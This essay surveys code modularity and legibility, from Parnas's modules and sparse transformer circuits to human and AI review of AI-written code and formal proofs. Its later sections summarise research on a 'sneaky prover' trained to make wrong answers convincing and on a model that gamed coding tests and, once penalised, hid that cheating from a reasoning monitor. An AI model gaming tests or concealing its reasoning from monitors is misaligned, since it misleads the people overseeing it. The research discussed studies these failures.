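Anyone who reads a self-modifying agent has to work out which pairs of its edits affect each other. Modularity reduces this work because a reader who knows that few connections run between the parts can rule out most pairs without checking them. Engineers usually design modules on purpose, but an automated search can't be expected to produce them unless something favours them, which is why Thompson's circuit had none.

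### Hiding a decision in each module

The classic argument for modules in software is Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). His example is a program that makes an index. It takes each line of text, produces every version that results from repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the versions alphabetically. From the line "modules hide decisions" it produces "decisions modules hide", "hide decisions modules" and the original.

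Parnas compared two ways of dividing this program. The first gives each step its own module, so separate modules read, rotate, sort and print the lines. These modules all use the same tables in memory, so each depends on how the tables store text. If a programmer stops packing four characters into each unit of memory, every module has to change. In the second division, one module stores the lines, and the others call a function that returns, say, the third character of the second word in line 5. Only the storage module contains the packing method, so a programmer can change it without changing the other modules.

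Parnas's rule is to list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to design each module so that it hides one of these decisions from the other modules. He thought this would also make the program easier to understand, but he called that his "subjective judgment". In the first division, readers of the printing module need to know something about the reading, rotating and sorting modules, because the tables make sense only in light of how those modules work. Parnas believed the second division avoided this problem. Students had built the second version in class projects, but a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, so this didn't test the rule on a large system.

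The two versions differ in the form that people read and edit, but they could be identical when they run. Parnas warned that the second could be slower because its modules constantly call one another, and he proposed a tool that would merge them when it assembled the final program. The boundaries between modules might then disappear from the running code but remain in the source. A trained neural network has no such source, so people have to find any modules in its weights, which are the running form.

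### A score for modularity

To look for modules in a network, researchers need a way to measure them. The standard score, $Q$, comes from *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, by Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan. For a network with $m$ connections and a proposed division into groups,

$$Q = \sum_s \left[\frac{l_s}{m} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $l_s$ is the number of connections inside group $s$, and $d_s$ is the sum of the number of connections at each node in the group. The first term is the share of all connections that lie inside the group. The second is the share we would expect there if every node kept its number of connections but they led to random nodes.

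This network consists of two triangles joined by one connection:

```
a           e
| \       / |
|  c --- d  |
| /       \ |
b           f
```

It has seven connections. If each triangle is a group, each has three internal connections, and its nodes have 2, 2 and 3 connections, which add up to 7. The score is

$$Q = 2\left[\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right] = \frac{5}{14} \approx 0.36$$

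Moving `c` into the other group lowers the score to about 0.12, and putting all six nodes in one group gives zero. A network's modularity usually means the highest score a program can find among the possible divisions.

The maximum score is 1, and Newman and Girvan report that networks with clear groups typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) advises caution with such figures, because the best score tends to rise with the size of the network, and even random networks can score very high. The formula measures only connections, not what the groups do, so a high score does not guarantee that a person could describe any of them.

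### Two pressures that produce modules

In 2005 the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed that modules can evolve if the goal keeps changing but each new goal combines the same sub-problems differently. They evolved logic circuits. One goal was to decide whether the inputs x and y differ and z and w also differ. Another was to decide whether at least one of these pairs differs. When the goal switched every 20 generations, the circuits evolved separate parts for the sub-problems, and could then adapt to a new goal with only a small change. With a fixed goal, evolution produced tangled circuits that were slower to adapt.

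It is unclear how many natural environments change in this way, or do so often enough. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a simpler pressure that doesn't require the goal to change, a penalty on connections. They used another problem from Kashtan and Alon's work, in which a small neural network receives an eight-pixel image and has to decide whether the left and right halves both contain certain patterns. The network can solve each half separately and then combine the answers.

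Clune and colleagues evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations, and repeated each version 50 times. One version selected networks only for correct answers on all 256 possible images. The other also favoured networks with a lower connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of their connections. This cost affected only a quarter of the selection decisions, chosen at random.

| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
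|---|---|---|
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a node that perfectly solves each half | 0% | 39% |

The last two rows are better evidence than $Q$, because they measure whether the modules match the parts of the problem. They also show that in 44% of the runs with a connection cost, the best division into two groups did not separate the left inputs from the right inputs.

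Clune and colleagues mapped the possible networks and found perfect performers at many levels of modularity, so selecting for performance alone would not favor modular networks. The perfect networks with the least wiring, however, were highly modular, which helps explain why selecting for less wiring as well as performance produced modularity. Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them did not have the same effect.

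Clune and colleagues then changed the problem so that a pattern on either side was enough. Networks evolved with a connection cost took a median of three generations to regain a perfect score, compared with 65 for the others. When the problem was changed in the opposite direction, the medians were 12 and 222.5. Here a simplicity pressure improved both performance and the ability to change, unlike many of the size penalties in genetic programming. However, the networks were tiny, with at most 14 nodes between the inputs and the output, and the problem divides neatly in two.

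The connection cost still raised $Q$, though by less, when the problem could not be divided into separate parts. The network had to decide whether any four pixels were on, which requires all eight inputs, so a reader would be wrong to assume that each module in such a network solved a separate part of the problem. Clune and colleagues state that modular networks are easier to understand, but their experiments tested how quickly evolution could adapt the networks, not whether people could explain them. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) later found that a connection cost also leads to modules arranged in a hierarchy, a structure people often use to organise large designs.

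### Language models with very few connections

Weight sparsity in language models is closely related to a connection cost. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI models in which nearly all the weights are zero. In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, the usual type of network for a language model, almost every weight is in use. Neurons in dense models tend to respond to many unrelated things, so it is hard to say what any one of them is for.

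After each update, the training procedure sets all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. It starts with a dense network and usually lowers the number of nonzero weights allowed over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of neurons and other small components, with the connections between them) that still did the task well when they froze everything outside it at its average value. At the same accuracy, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

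The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. It works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, the component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where a positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

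Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and treats the list as nested if the average is above a threshold. This explanation predicts that the model will make mistakes on long lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and a nested list begins with two opening brackets. After ten tokens the average is 0.2, so the model correctly treats the list as nested, but after 40 tokens it is 0.05, so the model should wrongly close the list with one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the full model failed on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is good evidence of legibility, and few of the other systems covered so far have passed such a test.

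Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. Making a model of a given size sparser makes it less capable. Increasing its total size while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its ability and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.

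Gao and colleagues think it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that having to train a new model is a downside, but the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean. They have also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple translations between the two at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The method had a weaker effect on a second task. The results are preliminary, but this approach might let people study parts of an efficient model through a more legible sparse one.

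### Whether the circuits are faithful

The three circuits that Gao and colleagues explained in detail had looked simple from the start, and each took a researcher about a day. Checking that the model really uses a circuit is a separate problem. They showed that removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the circuit's parts mattered. But those parts may work differently when the rest of the model is frozen.

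In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) tested this on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, and on the third only some of them did. Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. The circuit search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about ten nodes for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search had apparently assembled the circuit from parts that did other things.

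Some nodes also played different roles in the circuits than in the full model. In one circuit, a node indicated the gender of the first person in the sentence, but it did not do so in the full model. In another test, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time when both people in a sentence had the same gender, but many of the circuits got nearly all such sentences wrong, so a person who had studied one of those circuits would have predicted the opposite of what the model usually does.

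Drori blames the method of extracting circuits and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. The experiments also set the removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although they required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. If so, part of the apparent gain in legibility came from leaving out parts that the model uses.

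Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid this difficulty by removing one weight at a time and leaving the rest of the model intact. They record where the model's predictions change in a collection of text. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a word for speaking", which they test on new text. They find reliable rules for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

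This result, which does not depend on extracting circuits, supports the claim that sparse training makes a network more legible. Yet at least 85% of the nonzero weights in these sparse models still have no reliable short rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

A less resource-intensive approach is to limit how many neurons can be active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block to be active for any token. A language model described a sample of neurons, then used only the descriptions to predict which new passages would activate them. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. Cutting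 the number of active neurons from 64 to eight required only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the same accuracy. These results are encouraging, but they come from a very small model and very simple text.

### Training for separate modules

A network can have few connections and still not divide into separate modules. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) removed many of the weights from small image classifiers and found that the pruned networks often split into groups more cleanly than any of 320 shuffled copies. They were still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) then rewarded such groups during training, which made simple networks easier to divide with little loss of accuracy. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) gave each neuron a position in space and penalised long connections, much as Clune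 and colleagues had done, so that people could see the modules in a drawing. One drawing unexpectedly revealed several modules that voted on the answer.

How cleanly a network's weights divide into groups may be a poor guide to how it makes decisions. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% and then 90% of the weights from an image classifier. A measure of how cleanly the network divides, compared with shuffled copies, rose from 0.27 to 0.54 and then 1.03. Zhang also extracted the nodes behind the network's decisions for 100 kinds of image. In the original network, each decision used 15% of the nodes on average. In the pruned networks, each used slightly more, and different decisions shared at least as many nodes as before. The cleaner groups would not have helped a person understand any of these decisions.

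The two results are compatible because Zhang removed weights from a finished network, while Gao and colleagues trained theirs to work with few weights. Training for clean groups is also only a partial answer. In an experiment Zhang cites, image networks trained this way had smaller circuits for each kind of image, but their groups were no more specialised than before.

Developers can instead match modules to human categories by deciding in advance what each module is for. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds small modules to every layer of a language model and uses labels on the training data to determine which module learns from which text. If a developer labels all the texts about virology, one module learns mainly from those texts, and the developer can switch it off for most users.

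That gives people control over a capability, but it does not explain how the module works inside. The modules are also not fully independent. The method sometimes activates extra modules at random during training, and doing so too often causes interference that makes the rest of the model worse.

### A million lines with fixed boundaries

In software, people can write the boundaries down and have a program enforce them. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how an OpenAI team built an internal product by having the company's Codex agents write all the code, tests and documentation. After five months, the product had about a million lines and hundreds of internal users. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, had merged about 1,500 sets of changes, with an average net addition of roughly 670 lines each. Lopopolo estimates that the work would have taken ten times as long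 by hand.

The code is divided by subject, such as the application's settings, and each subject has the same six layers:

```
Types → Config → Repo → Service → Runtime → UI
```

The six layers run from data definitions to the user interface, and dependencies may go in only one direction. Shared services such as login and usage records must enter through a single interface, called Providers. Six layers could have 30 dependencies among them, counting each direction separately, but the one-way rule allows at most 15. An engineer changing one layer can ignore the layers that are not permitted to use it.

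Custom linters (programs that inspect code without running it) and structural tests reject any dependency that breaks the rules. Codex wrote these checks too, and their error messages include instructions to help the next agent repair the fault. Other rules limit file length and standardise names. Inside the boundaries, agents can write the code as they like.

Even with the rules, Codex copied existing patterns in the code, including bad ones, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote their preferences down as further rules and had agents regularly search for violations and propose repairs. Engineers can review most of these repairs in under a minute. Another agent looks for documentation that no longer matches the code.

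Lopopolo writes that the code is "optimized first for Codex's legibility", which is a different aim from legibility to people, though the two sometimes coincide. An agent cannot use a decision that exists only in a chat conversation, so the team records such decisions next to the code, where a new engineer can also find them. The team chose well-established technologies partly because Codex's training already covered them, and many programmers know them too. But the code does not always suit human taste in style, and the team accepts it if it is correct, maintainable and legible to later agents. Agents do most of the reviewing, and human review is optional.

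The account is good evidence that automated checks can maintain a fixed structure in a large codebase while agents change it very quickly. It is weaker evidence that the structure helped anyone understand the code. The team did not compare the codebase with one built without the rules, and Lopopolo reports no test of whether the engineers could explain a module or predict the effect of a change. He says nobody yet knows how well such a structure will stay coherent over years. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, argues that such rules "can only go so far" in replacing a developer's experience, and that the rules should direct people's attention to where it matters most.

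### Dependencies that the checks miss

A layered structure may also fail to match the changes people want to make. Adding a date of birth to a user's profile could mean editing the data definition, the storage code, the service that uses it and the screen that shows it. Parnas would probably have objected to layers that follow the order of processing. OpenAI's team reduces this problem by dividing the code by subject first, so an engineer at least knows where to look for all four edits.

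One module can also depend on another in a way that a linter cannot detect, which is a harder problem. In Parnas's index program, suppose the rotating module's interface guarantees every version of each line but does not specify their order. If the module happens to return them alphabetically, an agent could write a printing module that never sorts them. Every test would pass, and the printing module would use only the permitted functions. If another agent then made the rotating module faster and changed the order in doing so, the index would come out wrong. A person who had read either module with its interface would have had no warning of this.

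An agent judged by tests has no reason to avoid such shortcuts. Lopopolo's rules suggest that OpenAI's team ran into something similar. One is to check data where it enters a module, or to use interfaces with declared data types, so that agents don't build on guesses about what the data looks like. Another is to prefer shared tools to helper functions that agents write themselves. Without the second rule, an agent that needs a function from a forbidden layer could write its own copy. The linter would find no forbidden dependency, but a later correction to one copy would leave the other wrong.

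Stricter interfaces and better tests can catch many of these cases. For the index program, a test could shuffle the lines before passing them to the faulty printing module, which would fail at once. But someone first has to think of the hidden dependency, or shuffle everything that an interface leaves unspecified.

Faults can also arise when every module works as described. Suppose one module stores each user's permissions for ten minutes to save time, and another removes a user's access immediately when an administrator asks. Each matches its description, but together they let a dismissed employee keep reading files for up to ten minutes. Modularity still helps once someone notices the fault, because the two modules can interact in only a few places. To find it beforehand, a reader has to work out what the modules do together, which can't be learned from the layer diagram or from reading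 one module at a time.

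## Reviewing code that is written faster than people can read

Faults in how modules interact take time to find, and reviewers at AI companies now have far more code to check. Anthropic reports that before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged (added to its shared codebase). By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. *When AI builds itself* also reports that Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

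The 80% figure covers merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It can't trace every line Claude wrote, and the rest include automatically generated files, so people probably write well under a fifth of the code by hand. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But reviewers still have to read all the lines, including those that weren't worth writing.

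In a personal analysis, METR's Thomas Kwa considered how much of Anthropic's eightfold rise in lines of code might be padding. In a trial from early 2025, ten open-source developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. At a middle value of 1.83, the eightfold rise would mean about 4.4 times as much working functionality. Kwa calls the 1.83 figure sketchy and doubts that padding explains most of the recent growth, because output rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level in about half a year, when AI was already writing most of the code. He adds that researchers with no time to read their code may let it become longer still.

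Anthropic's staff do not fully agree on how easily another engineer can understand and build on Claude's code. Many thought it was worse than the company's human-written code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, and the company expected it to be better within the year. These are impressions, and Anthropic does not report measuring legibility directly by asking engineers to explain or change an unfamiliar module in a limited time.

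An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before engineers merge them. When Anthropic tested it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is a gain because engineers had missed all of these bugs, but about two-thirds would still have got through. The test covers only bugs that caused a visible failure in a product, and a mistake in training code may never cause one.

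Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for that test. According to *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026), engineers mark less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect in daily use, and the share of changes that get substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. The first figure would not include wrong comments that engineers ignored without marking.

The reviewer cannot approve a change, so a person still has to, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. It cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. If review takes a fifth of the time a change needs, and AI cuts the rest to nothing, changes can come out at most five times as fast. After that, a company can speed up only by making review quicker or doing less of it.

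### METR's assessment and what Anthropic redacted

Some outsiders were unimpressed by these figures. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thought that more AI-written code showed that AI was a helpful tool rather than "a great leap". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, gave a more detailed outside view. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

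Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. A combined benchmark score was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

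Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said these details could help other developers go faster. METR could name the categories of redacted evidence, which included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* for allowing the investigation, but he wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

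*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the details are redacted, so outsiders cannot see how METR weighed human review, which Anthropic itself had called a bottleneck in June. METR's main estimates are of the speed of progress and do not cover how well Anthropic's engineers understand the code behind it.

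In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How reading time grows: an illustration

Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day, and a colleague reviewed them at 200 lines an hour. Now the engineer directs an AI system that writes 800 lines a day. These numbers are invented, except for the eightfold increase.

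| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lines merged per engineer per day | 100 | 800 |
| Colleague's reading time | 0.5 hours | 4 hours |
| Engineer's own reading time | None, having written the code | 4 hours |
| Total | 0.5 hours | 8 hours |

Output rises eightfold, but the reading needed for two people to know the code rises sixteenfold, because the engineer no longer learns the code by writing it and must now read it too. Oertel and colleagues found that developers do learn something when they use a chat model to generate a method, so the four-hour estimate may be slightly too high.

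If the colleague still has only half an hour, they can read one line in eight carefully or skim all 800 at just over two seconds a line. If they set aside an hour a day, they leave 600 lines unread each day. After 20 working days, the backlog is 12,000 lines, which would take 60 hours to read.

A team can reduce its total reading by having only one person read each change, or by reading only the risky parts. The second option requires the team to know in advance which parts are risky.

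### Experiments with human reviewers

The illustration assumes that a reviewer is as good on the eight-hundredth line as on the first, but earlier studies suggest otherwise. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites one study that found larger changes had worse outcomes on every measure of review effectiveness it used, and another that found review was more effective for smaller changes. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) adds that reviewers often pay less attention to the later parts of a change.

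*First Come First Served* (2022) tested whether a file's position in a code review affects whether reviewers find its defects. Its 106 participants reviewed a Java change that spanned five files, two of which contained planted defects, and the experimenters switched the positions of those two files. Position made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. If half of reviewers would find such a defect in the first file, only about 26% would find it in the last.

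The evidence that splitting a large change into smaller ones helps reviewers is mixed. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), 28 professional developers and graduate students reviewed either a large change or the same work divided into coherent pieces. Those with the divided version reported fewer false defects, but they did not find more real ones or understand the reason for the change any better. A group of 28 is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

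These experiments used code in which people had planted the faults. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) gives a reason why AI-written code may be harder to review. Someone who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. Someone who reviews an AI-written change that has already passed its tests faces no such check, and may approve it in the mistaken belief that they understand it. In a well-known experiment, students similarly greatly overestimated how deeply they could explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers. Faulty AI-written code also tends to look right, because a language model writes what is likely to come next.

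*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. The AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive than the human code, but it contained more unused constructs and more high-risk security flaws. A reviewer who took its simplicity as a sign of safety would therefore be wrong more often. The study did not measure how well people reviewed the code.

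Telling reviewers that AI wrote a change might make them look more closely. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants admitted to a bias about code they believed a machine had generated. Some called it too complex and hard to understand, although people had written it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels for the author's job level and use of AI. The job level affected their ratings, but the AI label did not. If that holds elsewhere, labeling code as AI-written would no longer make reviewers more suspicious.

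An AI review can also change what human reviewers notice. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed code, sometimes starting from a ChatGPT review. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) reports that developers who had the AI review concentrated on the places it pointed to and overlooked problems elsewhere. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), these developers reported a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, saved no time and felt no more confident.

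A 2024 model wrote those reviews, and a current one would find more. But people may also rely more on a better reviewer, which would make them more likely to miss the problems it misses. Spinellis cites research from other fields in which people accepted wrong automated recommendations and missed problems that the automation had not raised. This effect is still largely untested with today's coding tools, and in October 2026 *Who Pays the Review Cost?* called for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue in people who review AI-written changes.

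### AI critics and false alarms

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early attempt by OpenAI to train a model specifically to find faults in code. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each one as if they had just discovered it. Other contractors compared critiques of this code, and their ratings supplied the reward for training the critic. Because the researchers knew where the inserted bugs were, they could check whether a critique had found them.

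Contractors preferred the critic models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the bugs occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code. The critic models also found more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but they sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead a person into making a mistake. A person working with a critic model found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. These results are more favourable than those of the later experiment with 29 developers, but the task was different, since ChatGPT's answers are short and a bug in one of them is usually in one place.

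A critic's designer has to choose how readily it reports a problem. CriticGPT generated several critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward score} + k \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

A larger $k$ selects longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and also invent more.

The rarer real bugs are, the larger the share of a critic's alarms that are false. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes contain a serious bug. A sensitive critic catches 40 of them but also flags 10% of the 950 sound changes, so 95 of its 135 alarms are false. A stricter critic catches only 25 but flags just 1% of the sound changes, so about 10 of its 35 alarms are false. Engineers would soon learn to ignore the first critic but would probably trust the second, even though it misses half the bugs.

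Engineers reject very few of the findings from Anthropic's reviewer, but it would have missed most of the bugs behind past incidents. These two figures may reflect a similar choice, but they measure different things and so do not establish it. The 2026 benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tests complete review agents, which can inspect the rest of a codebase and use development tools. It is designed to identify the kinds of change and codebase on which these agents fail, so that a company can direct its limited human attention there.

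### When the author and the reviewer share a model

An author and a reviewer built from the same model may misunderstand a task in the same way. Participants in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) worried that errors in code will go undetected if AI both writes and reviews it.

The problem is worse the more often reviewers miss the same bugs. If two reviewers each miss two-thirds of all bugs and their mistakes are independent, four-ninths of the bugs (44%) will get past both. If they always miss the same bugs, the second reviewer catches nothing new and 67% get through.

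Two AI reviewers make correlated mistakes even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

A small set of experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows one way this can happen in code. Each experiment used five Python functions, each with one planted bug. In the first two, Claude was the only reviewer, and a model from the same family wrote the code. Detection in the second experiment ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much specialised knowledge a bug required. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five runs, Claude questioned whether the input was in order but declared the calculation correct.

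For example, if the rate is 2% in one year and 4% two years later, a straight line gives 3% for the year between. A contract might require a different formula, but a reviewer couldn't tell that from the code.

The third experiment used four review tools, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Detection again ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model family. Using a different model can therefore help, but it cannot supply a requirement that nobody wrote down. The same experiments also included automated checks against written examples of correct behaviour, which targeted the exact bugs. Comparing these checks with the reviewers is unfair because the reviewers did not know what to look for, but the results still suggest giving the reviewer a statement of requirements that did not come from the code's author.

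Human reviewers have blind spots too, but theirs are less likely to match the model's. This is a reason to keep some human review even after automated reviewers find more bugs than people do on average. The same concern about shared blind spots applies to the 76% success rate Anthropic reports for Claude on the most open-ended coding tasks, because a Claude model judged whether the sessions succeeded.

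### Training a model to be easy to check

Another approach is to train the model that writes the code to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues, who measured the "legibility tax", did this for school mathematics using prover-verifier games. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. Larger models, the provers, write the solutions; their initial training used about a thousand times as much computing as the verifier's. A helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convince it. The verifier then learns from the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

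The sneaky prover is there to stop the helpful one from winning with superficial tricks. If a confident tone is enough to convince the verifier, the sneaky prover will adopt one too, and the verifier will have to learn to judge the argument instead.

People benefited even though only the small verifier took part in the training. As training progressed, people with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but they became less accurate on the sneaky prover's, whose false solutions grew more convincing. However, the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. When checking that model's solutions, people made nearly twice as many errors as they did on less heavily optimised ones.

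This is harder to apply to code because the training requires knowing which solutions are correct. School problems have known answers, but a large program has only tests, which may be incomplete. If a faulty program passes the tests, the training rewards the helpful prover for making the fault look convincing.

Later work found another danger in rewarding a model for how its text looks to a checker. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on coding tasks where it sometimes cheated, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. At first its written reasoning often mentioned plans to cheat, so a second model could catch the cheating by reading it. When the researchers penalised such reasoning heavily, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, which made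 its text more acceptable to the checker but less informative to people. The study concerns reasoning rather than finished code, but comments and explanations in code could change in the same way if a reviewer's approval were part of the reward.

### Reading the specification instead of the code

A formal proof lets people skip reading the code without relying on another model's opinion. The author writes a specification in a mathematical language, along with the program and a proof that the program meets it. Neither the program nor the proof has to be legible, even if the author was careless or dishonest, because a proof checker rejects any invalid step. People still have to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they want.

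The following program is in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It is meant to split a set of examples into one part for training a model and another for testing it.

```lean
def split (data : List Nat) : List Nat × List Nat :=
  (data, data.take 100)

theorem nothing_lost (data : List Nat) :
    ∀ x ∈ data, x ∈ (split data).1 ∨ x ∈ (split data).2 := by
  intro x h
  exact Or.inl h
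```

The specification is the statement after `nothing_lost`. It requires every example `x` in the data to be in the first part or the second. The last two lines prove it for every possible list.

The program is useless, however, because it puts all the data in the training part and copies the first 100 examples into the test part. The model will have seen every test question during training, so its score will be too high. The specification omitted the requirement that no example be in both parts.

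Adding that condition would rule out this program. But a program that puts everything in the training part and leaves the test part empty would satisfy both conditions, so the specification also has to state the size of the test part. If the data contains the same example twice, a simple cut after the hundredth example could put one copy on each side, which would violate the new condition, so the author has to decide what to do with duplicates. Near-duplicates, such as the same question in different words, are harder to handle because no short formula defines them.

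Here the specification is about as long as the program. For larger software, reading the specification instead of the code can save less work than people expect. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof that the core of an operating system is correct. The main specification took 4,900 lines of mathematical language, for 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 200,000 lines. Nobody has to read the proof, but a reviewer still has to read a specification more than half as long as the program, in a notation that fewer engineers know.

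Writing such long proofs used to be the main obstacle, but AI has made it much easier. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. On a related Dafny test, where models only had to add the proof to an existing program, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of these programs were small, and the models did not have to write the specifications.

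In 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described a larger example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* Claude had translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with little human guidance. It had also proved that decompressing any compressed data returns the original. This guarantee is valuable, and anyone can understand the few lines that state it, but it is not a complete specification, because a program that returned the data unchanged at both steps would also satisfy it.

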